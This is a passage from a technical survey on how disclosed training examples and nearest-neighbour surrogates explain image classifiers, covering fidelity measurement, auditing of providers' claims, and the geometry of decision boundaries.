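In one comparison on Fashion-MNIST, the mismatch between the final weights and the class means ended at 0.35 with SGD, 0.29 with Adam and 0.78 with AdamW, where zero would be full collapse. The spread within classes ended at 0.05, 0.04 and 0.20, respectively. That last value was still 97% lower than at the start of training, so even the AdamW networks grouped each class fairly tightly.

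Neither measure gives the fidelity of the nearest-class-mean rule, and a network can mostly agree with that rule without fully collapsing. Ben-Shaul and Dekel found that the rule's answers moved closer to the network's in language models they trained with AdamW on two-class tasks. Still, Zhao and colleagues' result means that a provider should measure the agreement instead of assuming it.

*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that, for networks trained with a squared loss and weight decay, the training loss and the spread within classes settle on different time scales, so a low training loss does not show that the classes have collapsed. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports a simpler indicator, the average length of the last-layer vectors. In its experiments, collapse began when this length reached a value specific to the model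 and the data set. Depth, width and weight decay changed how soon a network reached that value but had little effect on the value itself.

Many large models never reach this stage. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), which looks for the pattern in language models, lists among the pattern's usual requirements that nearly identical inputs have the same label and that training continues past zero error. Text routinely violates the first requirement because the same words can have different continuations.

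None of this affects the result for softmax outputs. If a network has a confident example of each class, one such example per class reproduces nearly all of its predictions, whether or not the network has collapsed. Collapse matters when a provider measures distance in the layer before the softmax, because there it determines whether so few points are enough.

### What the points can still add

High fidelity in softmax space is of little practical use to users, whether or not they can run the network. Those who can get softmax outputs already have the label, and those who cannot run the network can only compare pixels. With pixel distances, a tree of 8,536 images still misclassified 11% of digits. A hundred images would presumably do worse, especially if the provider had chosen them for their positions in softmax space.

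The points can still help explain an answer by showing which training examples the network treats as similar. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) reviews systems that pair a network, which makes the prediction, with a nearest-neighbour "twin", which finds similar training examples to go with it. In one case, a network labelled a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training examples were zeros that looked very much like cursive 6s, which made the mistake understandable in a way that the label and its score could not.

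But that twin could search the whole training set. A small disclosed set would include those unusual zeros only if the provider happened to choose them.

Twins also rely heavily on the network, since they weight the features of each example by their importance to it. Much of the research on twins concerns which weighting gives the highest fidelity. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) reports that a twin imitates the network better if it weights each internal activation by its connection to the predicted class. Using this weighting on a new input requires knowing which class the network predicted for it. The distance then depends on the prediction the twin is supposed to reproduce, so agreement between the twin and the network is less impressive than it looks.

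Good imitation can also make the examples less informative. In softmax space, all confident 7s lie in nearly the same place, so the nearest disclosed 7 may have a quite different shape from the user's. Collapse has a similar effect in the layer before. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts ten kinds of image into two groups, such as animals and objects. If each group collapsed to a single point, no classifier using the representation could tell the ten kinds apart with more than 20% accuracy. In their experiments, networks that collapsed more on a two-group task were less accurate after retraining on the original classes.

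Earlier layers keep more of the differences within a class. In a preliminary test by the same team, a network's first layer collapsed least. A provider could therefore take the label from the network and use an earlier layer to find disclosed images that resemble the user's input. The images would no longer produce the answer, so fidelity would not measure their value, and the provider would have to show in some other way that they help.

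## Measuring fidelity to the network

A fidelity figure such as 99.7% depends on which inputs the provider tested and how it counted matches between the surrogate and the network. The figure also means little unless the reader knows what a much cruder surrogate would have scored.

### Counting matches

The simplest measure is label agreement, the share of inputs to which the surrogate and the network assign the same label. The F-measure that Wu and colleagues report equals label agreement if one pools the decisions for all classes before computing it. Each mismatch then counts as one false positive for the class the surrogate chose and one false negative for the class the network chose, so precision and recall both equal the share of matching labels.

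The average of the F-measures for each class can be very different from label agreement. Suppose a network labels 990 of 1,000 scans healthy and 10 diseased, and a surrogate labels all of them healthy. Label agreement is 99%. The F-measure is 0.995 for the healthy class and zero for the diseased class, so the average is just under 0.50. The average is more informative here because the surrogate misses the diseased region entirely.

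Both measures ignore how confident the network is. Stanton and colleagues also compare the full score vectors, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a network output p and a surrogate output q, the divergence is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero only if p and q are identical. If the network gives (0.51, 0.49), a surrogate output of (0.99, 0.01) has the same label but a divergence of 1.57, while (0.49, 0.51) has a different label but a divergence below 0.001.

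A nearest-neighbour surrogate can return the softmax output of the nearest stored example as its class probabilities. Compared with the network's own probabilities, those from a surrogate with one confident example per class would score badly wherever the network is unsure. A tree with points near the boundaries might score much better, a difference that label agreement cannot measure.

The provider should measure fidelity on inputs that it did not use to build the surrogate. In one set of experiments by Stanton and colleagues, student networks matched their teachers almost perfectly on the training images, but agreement on test images was only about 84.5%. Wu and colleagues do not say which images their fidelity figures cover. The calculations below assume the standard test sets of 10,000 images and treat the F-measure as label agreement.

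### The agreement floor

Suppose a network errs on a share e of the inputs and a surrogate errs on a share e′. The inputs on which either one errs make up at most e + e′ of the total. Both give the true label on the rest, so they agree on at least 1 − e − e′ of the inputs. They agree on at most 1 − |e − e′|, because the model with more errors must be wrong on some inputs that the other gets right.

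For the two EB-trees, the limits are as follows.

| Data | Lowest possible agreement | Reported fidelity | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.85% | 99.72% | 99.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.67% | 99.56% | 99.87% |

The CIFAR-10 figure is 98% of the way from the lowest possible value to the highest, and the MNIST figure is 78%. The MNIST tree disagreed with its network on about 28 images, and the network made only 56 errors, so we can be sure only that the tree repeated at least about half of those errors.

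Stanton and colleagues avoided this problem on MNIST by using a worse teacher. They trained it on only 200 images, which gave it an accuracy of 84% to 86%, so a student of similar accuracy had to agree with it on only about 70% of the test images. With enough extra training images, the students agreed with the teacher on over 99%, which is strong evidence of copying. A provider would not want to degrade the network it sells, but it can test on harder inputs, where both models err more often and the minimum possible agreement is lower. If a network trained only on the digits 0 to 8 is tested on 9s, both models are always wrong, and the formula gives a minimum of zero.

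Two separately trained networks usually agree more often than the floor requires because they tend to misclassify the same hard images. Stanton and colleagues therefore train a control student from an independent teacher and measure how often it agrees with the original teacher. If the control agrees about as often as the real student does, the real student's agreement comes from general accuracy. The equivalent control for an EB-tree would be a second tree built from a separately trained network, using that network's own labels and softmax outputs.

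### When fidelity and accuracy come apart

On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of photographs, students often failed to match their teachers' predictions even when they classified well. When teacher and student had the same design, they agreed on fewer than 80% of the test images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best training method reached about 86% agreement, and the control students often did nearly as well as the real ones.

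Lack of capacity could not explain this, since some students had exactly the same design as their teachers. Longer training helped only a little. In a test with a smaller network, agreement on the training images rose from 79% after 300 passes through the data to 83.3% after 5,000. But when the student's starting weights were a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random ones, agreement reached nearly 100%, which shows that a good copy existed but ordinary training did not find it. An EB-tree avoids this difficulty because it uses the network's outputs directly.

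A surrogate can also have high fidelity without keeping the network's accuracy advantage over a simple model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained networks to predict numbers and approximated each network with a linear model. The paper measured fit with R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a model accounts for. On medical insurance costs, the linear surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored only 0.67.

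Part of this result is inevitable, because the linear model that best fits the true costs is by definition at least as accurate on those data as any linear surrogate. The size of the gap is harder to explain. If both linear fits were exact and all the figures came from the same data, a gap of 0.11 would mean that adding a linear correction to the network could raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Such an easy improvement seems unlikely, so some of the gap may come from how the surrogate was fitted or tested.

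Another of Eshbaugh's experiments trained the network and surrogate to predict California house prices, using homes in the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top tenth. But its predictions were less accurate than the network's in the middle range and more accurate in the top tenth, so one could not tell from the fidelity figure which model to trust.

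These experiments concern linear models and numerical predictions, but a classifier's surrogate can have a similar fault: it may match the network on easy images and fail on those that need a network. In the experiments of Mathy and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour rule on raw pixels misclassified about 308 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. If all 28 of the EB-tree's disagreements with the network were among those images, it would disagree on about 9% of them. A provider can rule this out by reporting fidelity separately for the images that a simple classifier gets wrong.

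### Disagreement near the boundary

If there are k mismatches among n inputs and p = k/n, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true mismatch rate, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This gives 0.19% to 0.40% for 28 mismatches among 10,000 images, and 0.33% to 0.59% for the 44 on CIFAR-10. These intervals account for chance in which images ended up in the test set, but not for the differences that would arise if the provider retrained the network.

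The surrogate can often disagree with the network near a boundary even when the overall disagreement rate is low. For example, if 200 of the MNIST test images were close to a boundary and 25 of the 28 mismatches were among them, the surrogate would disagree with the network on 12.5% of those images and only 0.03% of the others, while overall fidelity would still be 99.72%. The 12.5% estimate would also be much less certain, with an interval from 8.6% to 17.8%, because it would come from only 200 images.

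A provider can create more inputs near the boundary. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, draw random points in growing spheres around an input until they find one that the classifier labels differently, then sample around that point. They fit a local surrogate to these samples and measure its local fidelity, or how well it matches the classifier within a small ball around the original input.

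They compared their method with LIME, which is widely used and explains a prediction by fitting a linear model around the input. On a two-dimensional data set, LIME matched the classifier less well in small balls than in large ones, because its straight lines followed the boundary's general direction but missed its local bends. Sampling at the boundary raised average local fidelity on credit data from 0.67 to 0.85. Randomly changing an image's pixels produces pictures unlike those that users send, so a provider should report fidelity on these pictures separately from fidelity on real images.

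### Baselines and other checks

Separating the contribution of the disclosed points from that of the distances requires changing one and keeping the other. The most revealing baseline replaces the disclosed points with one example per class that the network classifies confidently, because these examples reproduce nearly all the labels when distances are between softmax outputs. The provider can also keep the disclosed points and their labels but measure distances with a separately trained network. If fidelity falls to the rate at which the two networks agree, the original fidelity came mainly from the distances.

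A report on fidelity should therefore contain at least these results:

- Fidelity with one confident example per class, using the same distances.
- The average and spread of fidelity over many random subsets of the same size as the disclosed set, again with the same distances.
- Fidelity with the same disclosed points and a different distance, such as pixel distance.
- Fidelity for each class. If all 28 MNIST mismatches were on images that the network labels 7, fidelity for that class would be only about 97%.
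- Fidelity at different distances from the boundary, with the number of inputs in each group.
- Fidelity on inputs from a new source, and on test inputs with small changes such as blur or noise.

When comparing two surrogates on the same images, one should look at those where exactly one matches the network. If the tree alone matches on 12 images and a baseline alone matches on 20, the baseline is ahead by eight, but chance could easily produce that difference.

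Some surrogates give predictions for only some inputs, so reports on them should also state the share of inputs covered. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) selects a few simple models that together imitate a complex one, and counts an input as covered if at least one of them comes close enough to the complex model's output. This criterion would be too lenient for disclosed examples, because a set with one example per class would always contain one with the right label and so would cover every input. A fair test must include the rule that decides which example to use for each input.

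### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures that apply to many kinds of explanation. One is consistency, the extent to which inputs with the same explanation get the same label from the network. For a nearest-neighbour rule, the explanation is the disclosed point closest to the input, so the consistency at an input x is the probability that another input with the same closest point has the same network label as x. Global consistency is the average of this probability over all inputs.

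Suppose a disclosed point is the closest one for a large group of inputs, and the network labels 90% of them A and 10% B. Consistency is 0.9 for the As and 0.1 for the Bs, so average consistency is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the disclosed point is labeled A, fidelity in this group is 90%. If the provider mislabels it B, fidelity falls to 10%, but consistency stays at 0.82 because consistency depends only on how the rule groups the inputs.

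A result of Dasgupta and colleagues implies that one minus the consistency is at most twice the share of mismatches. The MNIST tree has a fidelity of 99.72%, so its consistency must be at least 99.44%. The overall consistency therefore adds little, but separate figures for each node would show which disclosed points represent mixed groups.

Sufficiency is a stricter requirement. If an explanation for one input also applies to another, both should get the same label, even if the method explained the second differently. Measuring this requires a definition of when a disclosed point applies to an input, and Dasgupta and colleagues suggest two. If a point applies only to inputs that are closer to it than to any other disclosed point, sufficiency is the same as consistency, but it is hard to check whether a point applies without the whole disclosed set. If a point applies to every input within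 some distance τ, the check is easier, but an input can lie within τ of two points with different labels.

In the earlier example on a line, where the network switches from A to B at 4.6, typical points score higher than boundary points under this second definition. Suppose τ is 1 and the inputs are spread evenly. The boundary point at 4, an A, applies to inputs from 3 to 5, and the network labels 80% of them A. The boundary point at 5, a B, applies to inputs from 4 to 6, and the network labels 70% of them B. For the typical points at 2 and 7, the share is 100%. A provider could therefore raise its sufficiency by disclosing typical points, even though they locate the boundary less reliably.

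Both measures depend on the inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues divided census records into two populations, the second with a much larger share of higher earners. Of the four explanation methods, one was the most consistent in the first population and a different one in the second. A user should therefore repeat the measurement on their own data.

Estimating consistency requires at least two inputs with each explanation, and a small disclosed set makes this easier because the same explanations keep recurring. For a sample of n inputs, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 4/n plus a term for explanations that appear rarely or never in the sample. If 10,000 images were spread evenly over the 102 nodes of the MNIST tree, each node would have about 98, so the extra term would be negligible and the estimate would typically be within about 0.02 of the true value.

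If every input gets a different explanation, nobody can check the method's consistency from a finite sample. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two such methods can give identical explanations on any finite sample even though one has perfect consistency and the other has a consistency of 0.5.

### Who can check the claim

The provider chooses the disclosed points and usually measures the fidelity too. It may want to leave out embarrassing examples, and high fidelity in softmax space does not prevent this. A few confident examples determine nearly all the labels, so the provider can choose the most flattering ones and lose almost no fidelity.

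*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) examines a related deception, in which a provider alters the list of words that supposedly led a text classifier to its decision. Such explanations misled people in an experiment with 200 participants. Schneider and colleagues also prove that outsiders cannot detect some lies from the answers and explanations alone. A provider that always swaps two labels and gives explanations to match looks just like an honest provider with a different model.

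It is easier to catch a provider hiding a feature's influence than one cherry-picking training points. If two inputs differ only in that feature and the classifier treats them differently, the feature must matter. This test does not work for cherry-picked training points, because leaving out an example contradicts nothing the provider has said.

Users can measure fidelity themselves if they can query the network and run the surrogate independently. They can run it independently if it uses pixel distances, but for softmax distances they depend on vectors that the provider returns. If the true mismatch rate is 0.28%, they need about 1,070 random queries for a 95% chance of finding even one mismatch. About 600 queries without a mismatch would support a claim of at least 99.5% fidelity.

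Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, object that such checks put the whole burden on the customer. They also cite a 2024 result by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg that auditing local explanations this way is hard. A provider could also use one network for the auditors and another for the customers.

Their system prevents such swaps with cryptography. The provider first publishes a commitment, a string that binds the provider to one set of network weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then sends a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the LIME explanation correctly from those weights. The customer can verify the proof but learns nothing more about the weights. LIME draws random points around the input, and a dishonest provider might pick convenient ones, so the provider commits to one random number, the customer sends another, and the sum of the two determines the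 points.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on tabular data with 14 to 23 features and neural networks with two layers of 16 units. For standard LIME, creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and verifying it took about 0.12 seconds. A version that first searches for a nearby boundary took almost five minutes per proof. The proofs show that the provider followed the procedure, but not that the explanation is good. A provider could train a network to make biased decisions and produce innocent-looking explanations, and the proofs would still be valid.

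A provider could use the same approach to prove that it passed an input through the committed network and searched a published tree correctly. This would take one run of the network per answer, compared with 300 for each LIME explanation in these tests. But LeNet-5 is far larger than the networks Yadav and colleagues used. Proving that the provider chose the disclosed points by its stated algorithm would be harder still, because the proof would have to cover the whole training set.

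### Regions with a proven label

A fidelity count covers only the tested inputs. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, instead compute regions in which every possible input provably gets the same label. They write the network as a set of logical constraints, fix the input to an example that the network labels c, and add the constraint that the label is not c. These constraints contradict one another. Craig interpolation then uses the proof of the contradiction to find a condition that the example meets and that guarantees the label c for every input that meets it.

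A provider could publish such a condition with each disclosed point. Users could then check whether their input meets it without querying the network or measuring any distance. An input that meets none of the conditions would get no answer, whereas the nearest-neighbour rule gives every input an answer, but without a guarantee.

The conditions can be too long for people to read. For an MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 200 units, computing one took about ten seconds per image. Three of the five versions of the method produced an average of 209 equations and inequalities. Another produced more than 67,000, and the most cautious version gave a region containing only the original image. Labbaf and colleagues tried to simplify the conditions from the other four versions but reached their two-hour limit. In a separate test with one to four hidden layers of 50 units, the running time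 rose considerably with depth. They leave convolutional networks to future work, so the method does not yet cover either network in the EB-tree experiments.

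## What a pair of points on either side of a boundary tells

Every edge of an EB-tree joins two training images that the network puts in different classes. Wu and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two images can explain the boundary near them. They offer pairs of a 6 and an 8 from their MNIST tree as hints about the small features that separate these digits. An opposing pair is two disclosed points that the network puts in different classes and that the provider shows together. A user can infer very little about the boundary from the pair's labels without already having a rule for assigning classes to other points.

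### At least one change of label

Suppose the network labels a point a as A and a point b as B. The segment between them consists of the points (1 − t)a + tb, for t from 0 to 1. It starts in the decision region of A and ends outside it, so it contains at least one boundary point.

The two labels don't show where on the segment between the points the label changes, or how often. With two classes, the number of changes must be odd, but it could be one or seven. With more classes, a segment between points labeled A and B may pass through the region of a third class, C. The label then changes from A to C and from C to B, and the segment may never touch a boundary between A and B. The pair also doesn't show how the boundary is oriented where the segment crosses it, or which feature of the input caused the change.

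When the inputs are images, each point between the two ends of the segment is a blend of both images. The midpoint between a 6 and an 8 shows both digits overlaid at half strength, and few users would ever send such an image. The one crossing that must exist may therefore lie among inputs that don't matter in practice.

The segment between the two points lies in the input space. Wu and colleagues prefer short edges because these bracket the boundary tightly, but they measure length between softmax outputs, where the boundary's position is already known. Two images with outputs (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) are only 0.14 apart in that space, even if their pixels have little in common. A short edge in the tree can therefore join two images that are far apart in the input space.

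### Three boundaries that fit the same pair

Suppose the network labels (0, 0) as A and (4, 0) as B. The lines x = 1, x = 2 and x + y = 3 all separate the two points, but they divide the rest of the plane differently.

| Boundary | Label at (1.5, 0) | Label at (2.5, 0) | Label at (0.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | B | B | A |
| x = 2 | A | B | A |
| x + y = 3 | A | A | B |

The nearest-neighbour rule always puts the boundary at x = 2, the line halfway between the points, but the network's own boundary could be any of the three.

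The two points differ only in x, but the network may still use y. If the boundary is x + y = 3, for example, both features matter equally. When the points differ in both features, it is even harder to tell which one matters. If A is at (0, 0) and B is at (4, 4), the boundaries x = 2, y = 2 and x + y = 4 all separate the points and cross the segment between them at its midpoint. The first network uses only x, the second uses only y, and the third uses both. The same problem arises with images of digits, where two images can differ in hundreds of pixels.

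### Locating a crossing with queries

A user who can query the network can find a crossing by bisection, which needs only labels. Suppose the label changes from A to B at 2.7 on the segment from (0, 0) to (4, 0). The user queries the midpoint, (2, 0), and gets A, so the label must change between 2 and 4. Queries at 3 and then 2.5 return B and A. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the crossing to within 4/1024, or about 0.004.

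Bisection finds only one crossing. If the label changes at 0.9, 1.8 and 3.1, the first query returns A, so the search moves to the upper half and closes in on 3.1, missing the other two crossings. A midpoint can also fall in a third class, C. Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, use a similar search that reports failure when this happens. A user could instead continue with either half, since the ends of each half still have different labels, but might end up at a boundary between A and C.

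Finding every crossing requires examining the whole segment. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) space their samples using a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change. Suppose a two-class network's score for A changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance and equals 0.8 at some point. The score must fall by 0.3 to reach the boundary, so there is no boundary within 0.6 units of that point. Enough such intervals can cover the whole segment except the immediate surroundings of the crossings.

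They applied this to a 12-layer network that distinguished ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers computed from each image instead of its pixels. Most segments between images crossed the boundary just once, so bisection would usually have found the only crossing. Some segments crossed it several times, and this happened more often when the images came from the test set.

Two disclosed points with the same label don't guarantee that everything between them has that label. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drew straight segments between every two test images of ships that the network had classified correctly, and 11% of these segments left the ship region and came back. The region was still in one piece, because a path of several segments joined any two of the ships without leaving it.

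Even an exact crossing point doesn't give the boundary's direction. For example, the lines x = 3 and x + y = 3 both cross the segment at (3, 0). We can distinguish them with a second segment, from (0, 2) to (4, 2), which the first line crosses at x = 3 and the second at x = 1. Two crossings are enough to fix a straight boundary in the plane, but a flat boundary in the higher-dimensional space of images takes many more.

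### What a hundred edges can fix

The MNIST tree of Wu and colleagues has 102 nodes and therefore 101 edges. Ten digits form 45 pairs of classes, so there are about 2.2 edges per pair on average. The edges may be spread unevenly. Nine are enough to connect ten classes, so two digits that the network rarely confuses may have no edge between them.

A flat boundary in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images consists of the points where w·x + b = 0. The vector w has 784 entries, and b is a single number. Multiplying all 785 numbers by the same nonzero factor doesn't move the boundary, so it has 784 degrees of freedom. Each known boundary point gives one equation, so determining the boundary takes 784 points in general position, with none of them redundant. Even if all 101 edges crossed the same flat boundary, the crossings would be too few to determine it. Without queries, the user knows only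 the labels at the two ends of each edge, not where the edge crosses the boundary.

Real boundaries can also be curved. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) treats them as smooth surfaces with one dimension fewer than the input space, and measures a network's complexity by their volume. For MNIST, the surfaces have 783 dimensions, and each crossing is a single point on one of them.

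The count of 784 overstates the difficulty because images of digits fill only a small part of the input space, and users need the boundary only there. If the 6s and 8s near the boundary varied in ten independent ways, ten crossings would determine a flat boundary among them. But ten crossings is still several times as many as an average pair of classes gets.

### When two examples are enough

If a learner has a fixed rule for choosing a boundary, a pair of points can determine the whole boundary. *Decision surfaces using NN "opposing pairs"* notes that two points opposite each other across a flat surface reproduce it exactly under the nearest-neighbour rule. The same page shows imperfect attempts to reproduce a parabola, a circle and a square.

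In *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, Liu and Zhu (2015) study how the number of examples needed to teach a classifier depends on the learner. They assume the teacher knows both the target classifier and the learner's algorithm. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that makes the learner adopt the target.

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the target labels numbers below 9 as −1 and the rest as +1. The learner keeps every threshold that fits the examples. Two examples, 8 with the label −1 and 9 with the label +1, leave only the threshold 9. If the inputs can be any real number, this learner needs infinitely many examples, because there are always more thresholds between the two closest examples with different labels.

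A support vector machine needs only two examples on the real line because, of all the thresholds that fit them, it uses the one in the middle. Liu and Zhu prove that two examples are also enough in any number of dimensions, for both support vector machines and logistic regression. If the boundary has to pass through the origin, one is enough. The machine's weight vector is a weighted sum of its examples, so with a single example it must point along that example, and the boundary must be perpendicular to it.

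*The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) reports that a perceptron, a simpler linear classifier, needs a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions to learn the same kind of boundary through the origin. A perceptron can end up with any weights that fit its examples, so the examples themselves must rule out every wrong direction. In 784 dimensions, the perceptron therefore needs on the order of hundreds of examples, while the other learner needs one.

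The teacher in these results can also invent examples. To teach a support vector machine the boundary x + y = 3, the teacher could show an A at (1, 1) and a B at (2, 2), which mirror each other across the line. For the boundary x = 1, (0, 0) and (2, 0) would work. A provider has to choose from its training images, a restriction that Liu and Zhu don't consider. Two real images are unlikely to mirror each other across the network's boundary, because they differ in slant, thickness and position as well as in whatever the network uses to separate the classes. A support vector machine trained on such a pair would learn the surface halfway between them, which may run in quite a different direction from the network's boundary.

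A person looking at a 6 and an 8 probably doesn't learn from the pair this way, by working out the surface halfway between them in 784 dimensions. They are more likely to look for a difference they can name, such as whether the upper loop is closed, and assume the network relies on it.

Pairs could be more useful than the count of dimensions suggests, because a person may be considering only a few rules. If someone has eight possible rules in mind and each new pair excludes half of those left, three pairs are enough to leave one. But this works only if the network's rule is one of the eight. Otherwise, the person may settle on a rule that fits every pair shown and still fails on new images. Two people can also pick different rules after seeing the same pair, so the provider would have to test how well people predict the network's outputs.

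### Boundaries much closer than any training image

Measurements on real networks show that the nearest boundary is usually far closer to an image than any training image from another class is. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They computed the smallest distance between training images of different classes, leaving out a few duplicates and very noisy images. They also trained ordinary networks and tested them on images altered to cause errors, with a limit on how much any pixel value could change.

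| Data | Smallest distance between classes | Largest change allowed | Accuracy | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (smaller network) | 0.737 | 0.1 | 99.20% | 59.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 93.47% | 7.89% |

On CIFAR-10, changes of at most 0.031 made the network misclassify essentially every test image. A boundary therefore lay within 0.031 of essentially every image the network had classified correctly, and 0.031 is about a seventh of the smallest distance between classes. The same was true of the training images, all of which the network had labelled correctly before the changes. Each photograph in any opposing pair would therefore have been much closer to a boundary than to the other photograph.

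Training pairs miss these boundaries because the direction of a change matters as much as its size. Suppose a linear classifier adds up the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1. Changing every value by 0.031 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by about 95. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only 1.7. An attack follows the weights much more closely than the difference between two photographs does, so two photographs can be far apart before the label changes between them.

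A nearest-neighbour rule on pixels would behave very differently from such a network. Under the distance Yang and colleagues use, a rule built from all the CIFAR-10 training images keeps each one's label for any change below 0.106, half the smallest distance between classes. The network and the rule therefore disagree about slightly altered versions of nearly every training image. Yang and colleagues use a similar classifier, which assigns each input to the closest class, to prove that when classes are separated, some classifier is always both accurate and resistant to small changes, although ordinary training didn't produce one.

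Other training methods can push the boundary further away. One method, which penalises changes in the output when the input changes slightly, reached 84.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.58% on images altered by an attack. The attack found no boundary within 0.031 of nearly half the images, although a stronger one might have. Opposing pairs from such a network would be somewhat less misleading about how close the boundary is, but the network would be less accurate.

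*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that boundaries lie close to inputs within large continuous subspaces, not just in a few directions. In its tests on MNIST, the distances from inputs to the boundary varied less when the same network was retrained from a different random start than they did between images.

### Different networks, same pairs

An opposing pair with correct labels fits every network that classifies both images correctly. If a provider shows an ordinary 6 next to an ordinary 8, almost any good MNIST network would label both correctly, wherever its boundary lies. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) points out that models with similar test accuracy may not compute the same function.

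In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) plotted the decision regions of image classifiers and found visible differences between network designs. Repeated training runs of one design gave much more similar boundaries, especially for wide networks, which have many units in each layer. They also report that very narrow networks were highly reproducible, and that networks at both extremes of width had relatively few decision regions. A user may therefore learn something about the boundary from the network's design that they can't learn from a pair of correctly labelled images.

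The provider's choice of images gives some information about the network, because the EB-tree favours images that were difficult for this network to classify, and different images might be difficult for another. Images that the network misclassifies give even more information. For example, if it labels a 7 with a long bottom stroke as a 2, a pair that includes this 7 rules out every network that classifies it correctly.

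### Computing points on the boundary

A provider can show where the boundary is without a second training image by directly computing points on it, which Yousefzadeh and O'Leary call flip points. To find the flip point closest to an image, they minimise the distance from the image while requiring that the two classes have equal scores and that no other class scores higher. There may be several local solutions, so they can't guarantee that they have found the closest point, but different algorithms almost always gave the same one.

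A method that needs less computation treats the network as linear and estimates the distance to the boundary from how fast the scores change at the image. On the network for ships and planes, the estimate was about half the true distance for images very close to the boundary, and sometimes a twentieth or less for images farther away. Searching in the same direction until the label changed was much more accurate. The crossings it found were on average 1.06 times as far away as the closest flip point, but for 7% of the images the search left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary.

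Flip points also show how the boundary bends. If it were flat, both scores would stay at 0.5 along the segment between any two flip points. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary plotted several of these segments and found that the scores moved well away from 0.5, so a flat surface would have been a poor approximation. Karimi and colleagues measure this bending by taking evenly spaced points between two boundary points and counting the label changes between neighboring points, relative to the number of points.

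The DeepDIG method also tries to keep the boundary points realistic. It trains a network to alter an image slightly so that the classifier puts the altered copy in a chosen other class. A second network alters that copy until the classifier returns the original label. The two altered images are on opposite sides of the boundary and normally close together, so bisection between them soon reaches a point where the classifier's scores for the two classes are nearly equal.

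Such points locate the boundary far better than a pair of training images, but a person may learn less from them. When a change of 0.031 per pixel is enough to reach the boundary, the flip point looks almost exactly like the original photograph, so a user comparing the two sees nothing that distinguishes a ship from a plane. Training images from different classes differ visibly, though many of the differences may be irrelevant to the network.

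Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, look for boundary images with visible changes. Their tool, Mimicry, uses an image generator trained on the same data as the classifier. It starts with a generated image, finds the class with the second-highest score, and mixes in features of that class until the two scores are nearly equal. For example, a 5 might gradually take on the shape of a 6. Human assessors judged that the images usually remained valid. A provider could show the start and end of such a sequence as an opposing pair. The user would then see one gradual change, whereas two separate training images would differ in many unrelated ways. The sequence still reaches only one point on the boundary, and the generator determines the route.

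Flip points are easier to interpret when the inputs are facts about a person. In *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020), Yousefzadeh and O'Leary illustrate this with a model that recommends against bail for an unemployed 40-year-old with two prior arrests. Being at least 54 or having no prior arrests would each reverse the recommendation on its own, but finding work or having only one prior arrest would not. The smallest change that would reverse it combines two features, an age of 45 and one prior arrest.

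To get these answers, they hold the other features fixed and search along one feature or a chosen group. This shows which features can change the label, at least for that person, whereas an opposing pair of real defendants would differ in many features at once. But some combinations make little sense. For example, raising someone's income while keeping their net worth fixed may describe a person who is unlikely to exist.

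All these methods find places where the label changes, but none shows that the label stays the same elsewhere. The logical conditions of Labbaf and colleagues guarantee the same label for every input that meets them. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) extends that work to deeper networks by fixing some internal units in the on or off state they have at a given example, which makes the logical problem much easier to solve. The conditions are still long and complicated.

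Such conditions, combined with an opposing pair, could limit where all the crossings are. Suppose that on the segment between (0, 0) and (4, 0), one condition guarantees the label A from x = 0 to x = 1.2, and another guarantees B from x = 2.9 to x = 4. Every change of label must then lie between x = 1.2 and x = 2.9, including any that bisection would miss.

### Attributing the surrogate's answer to features

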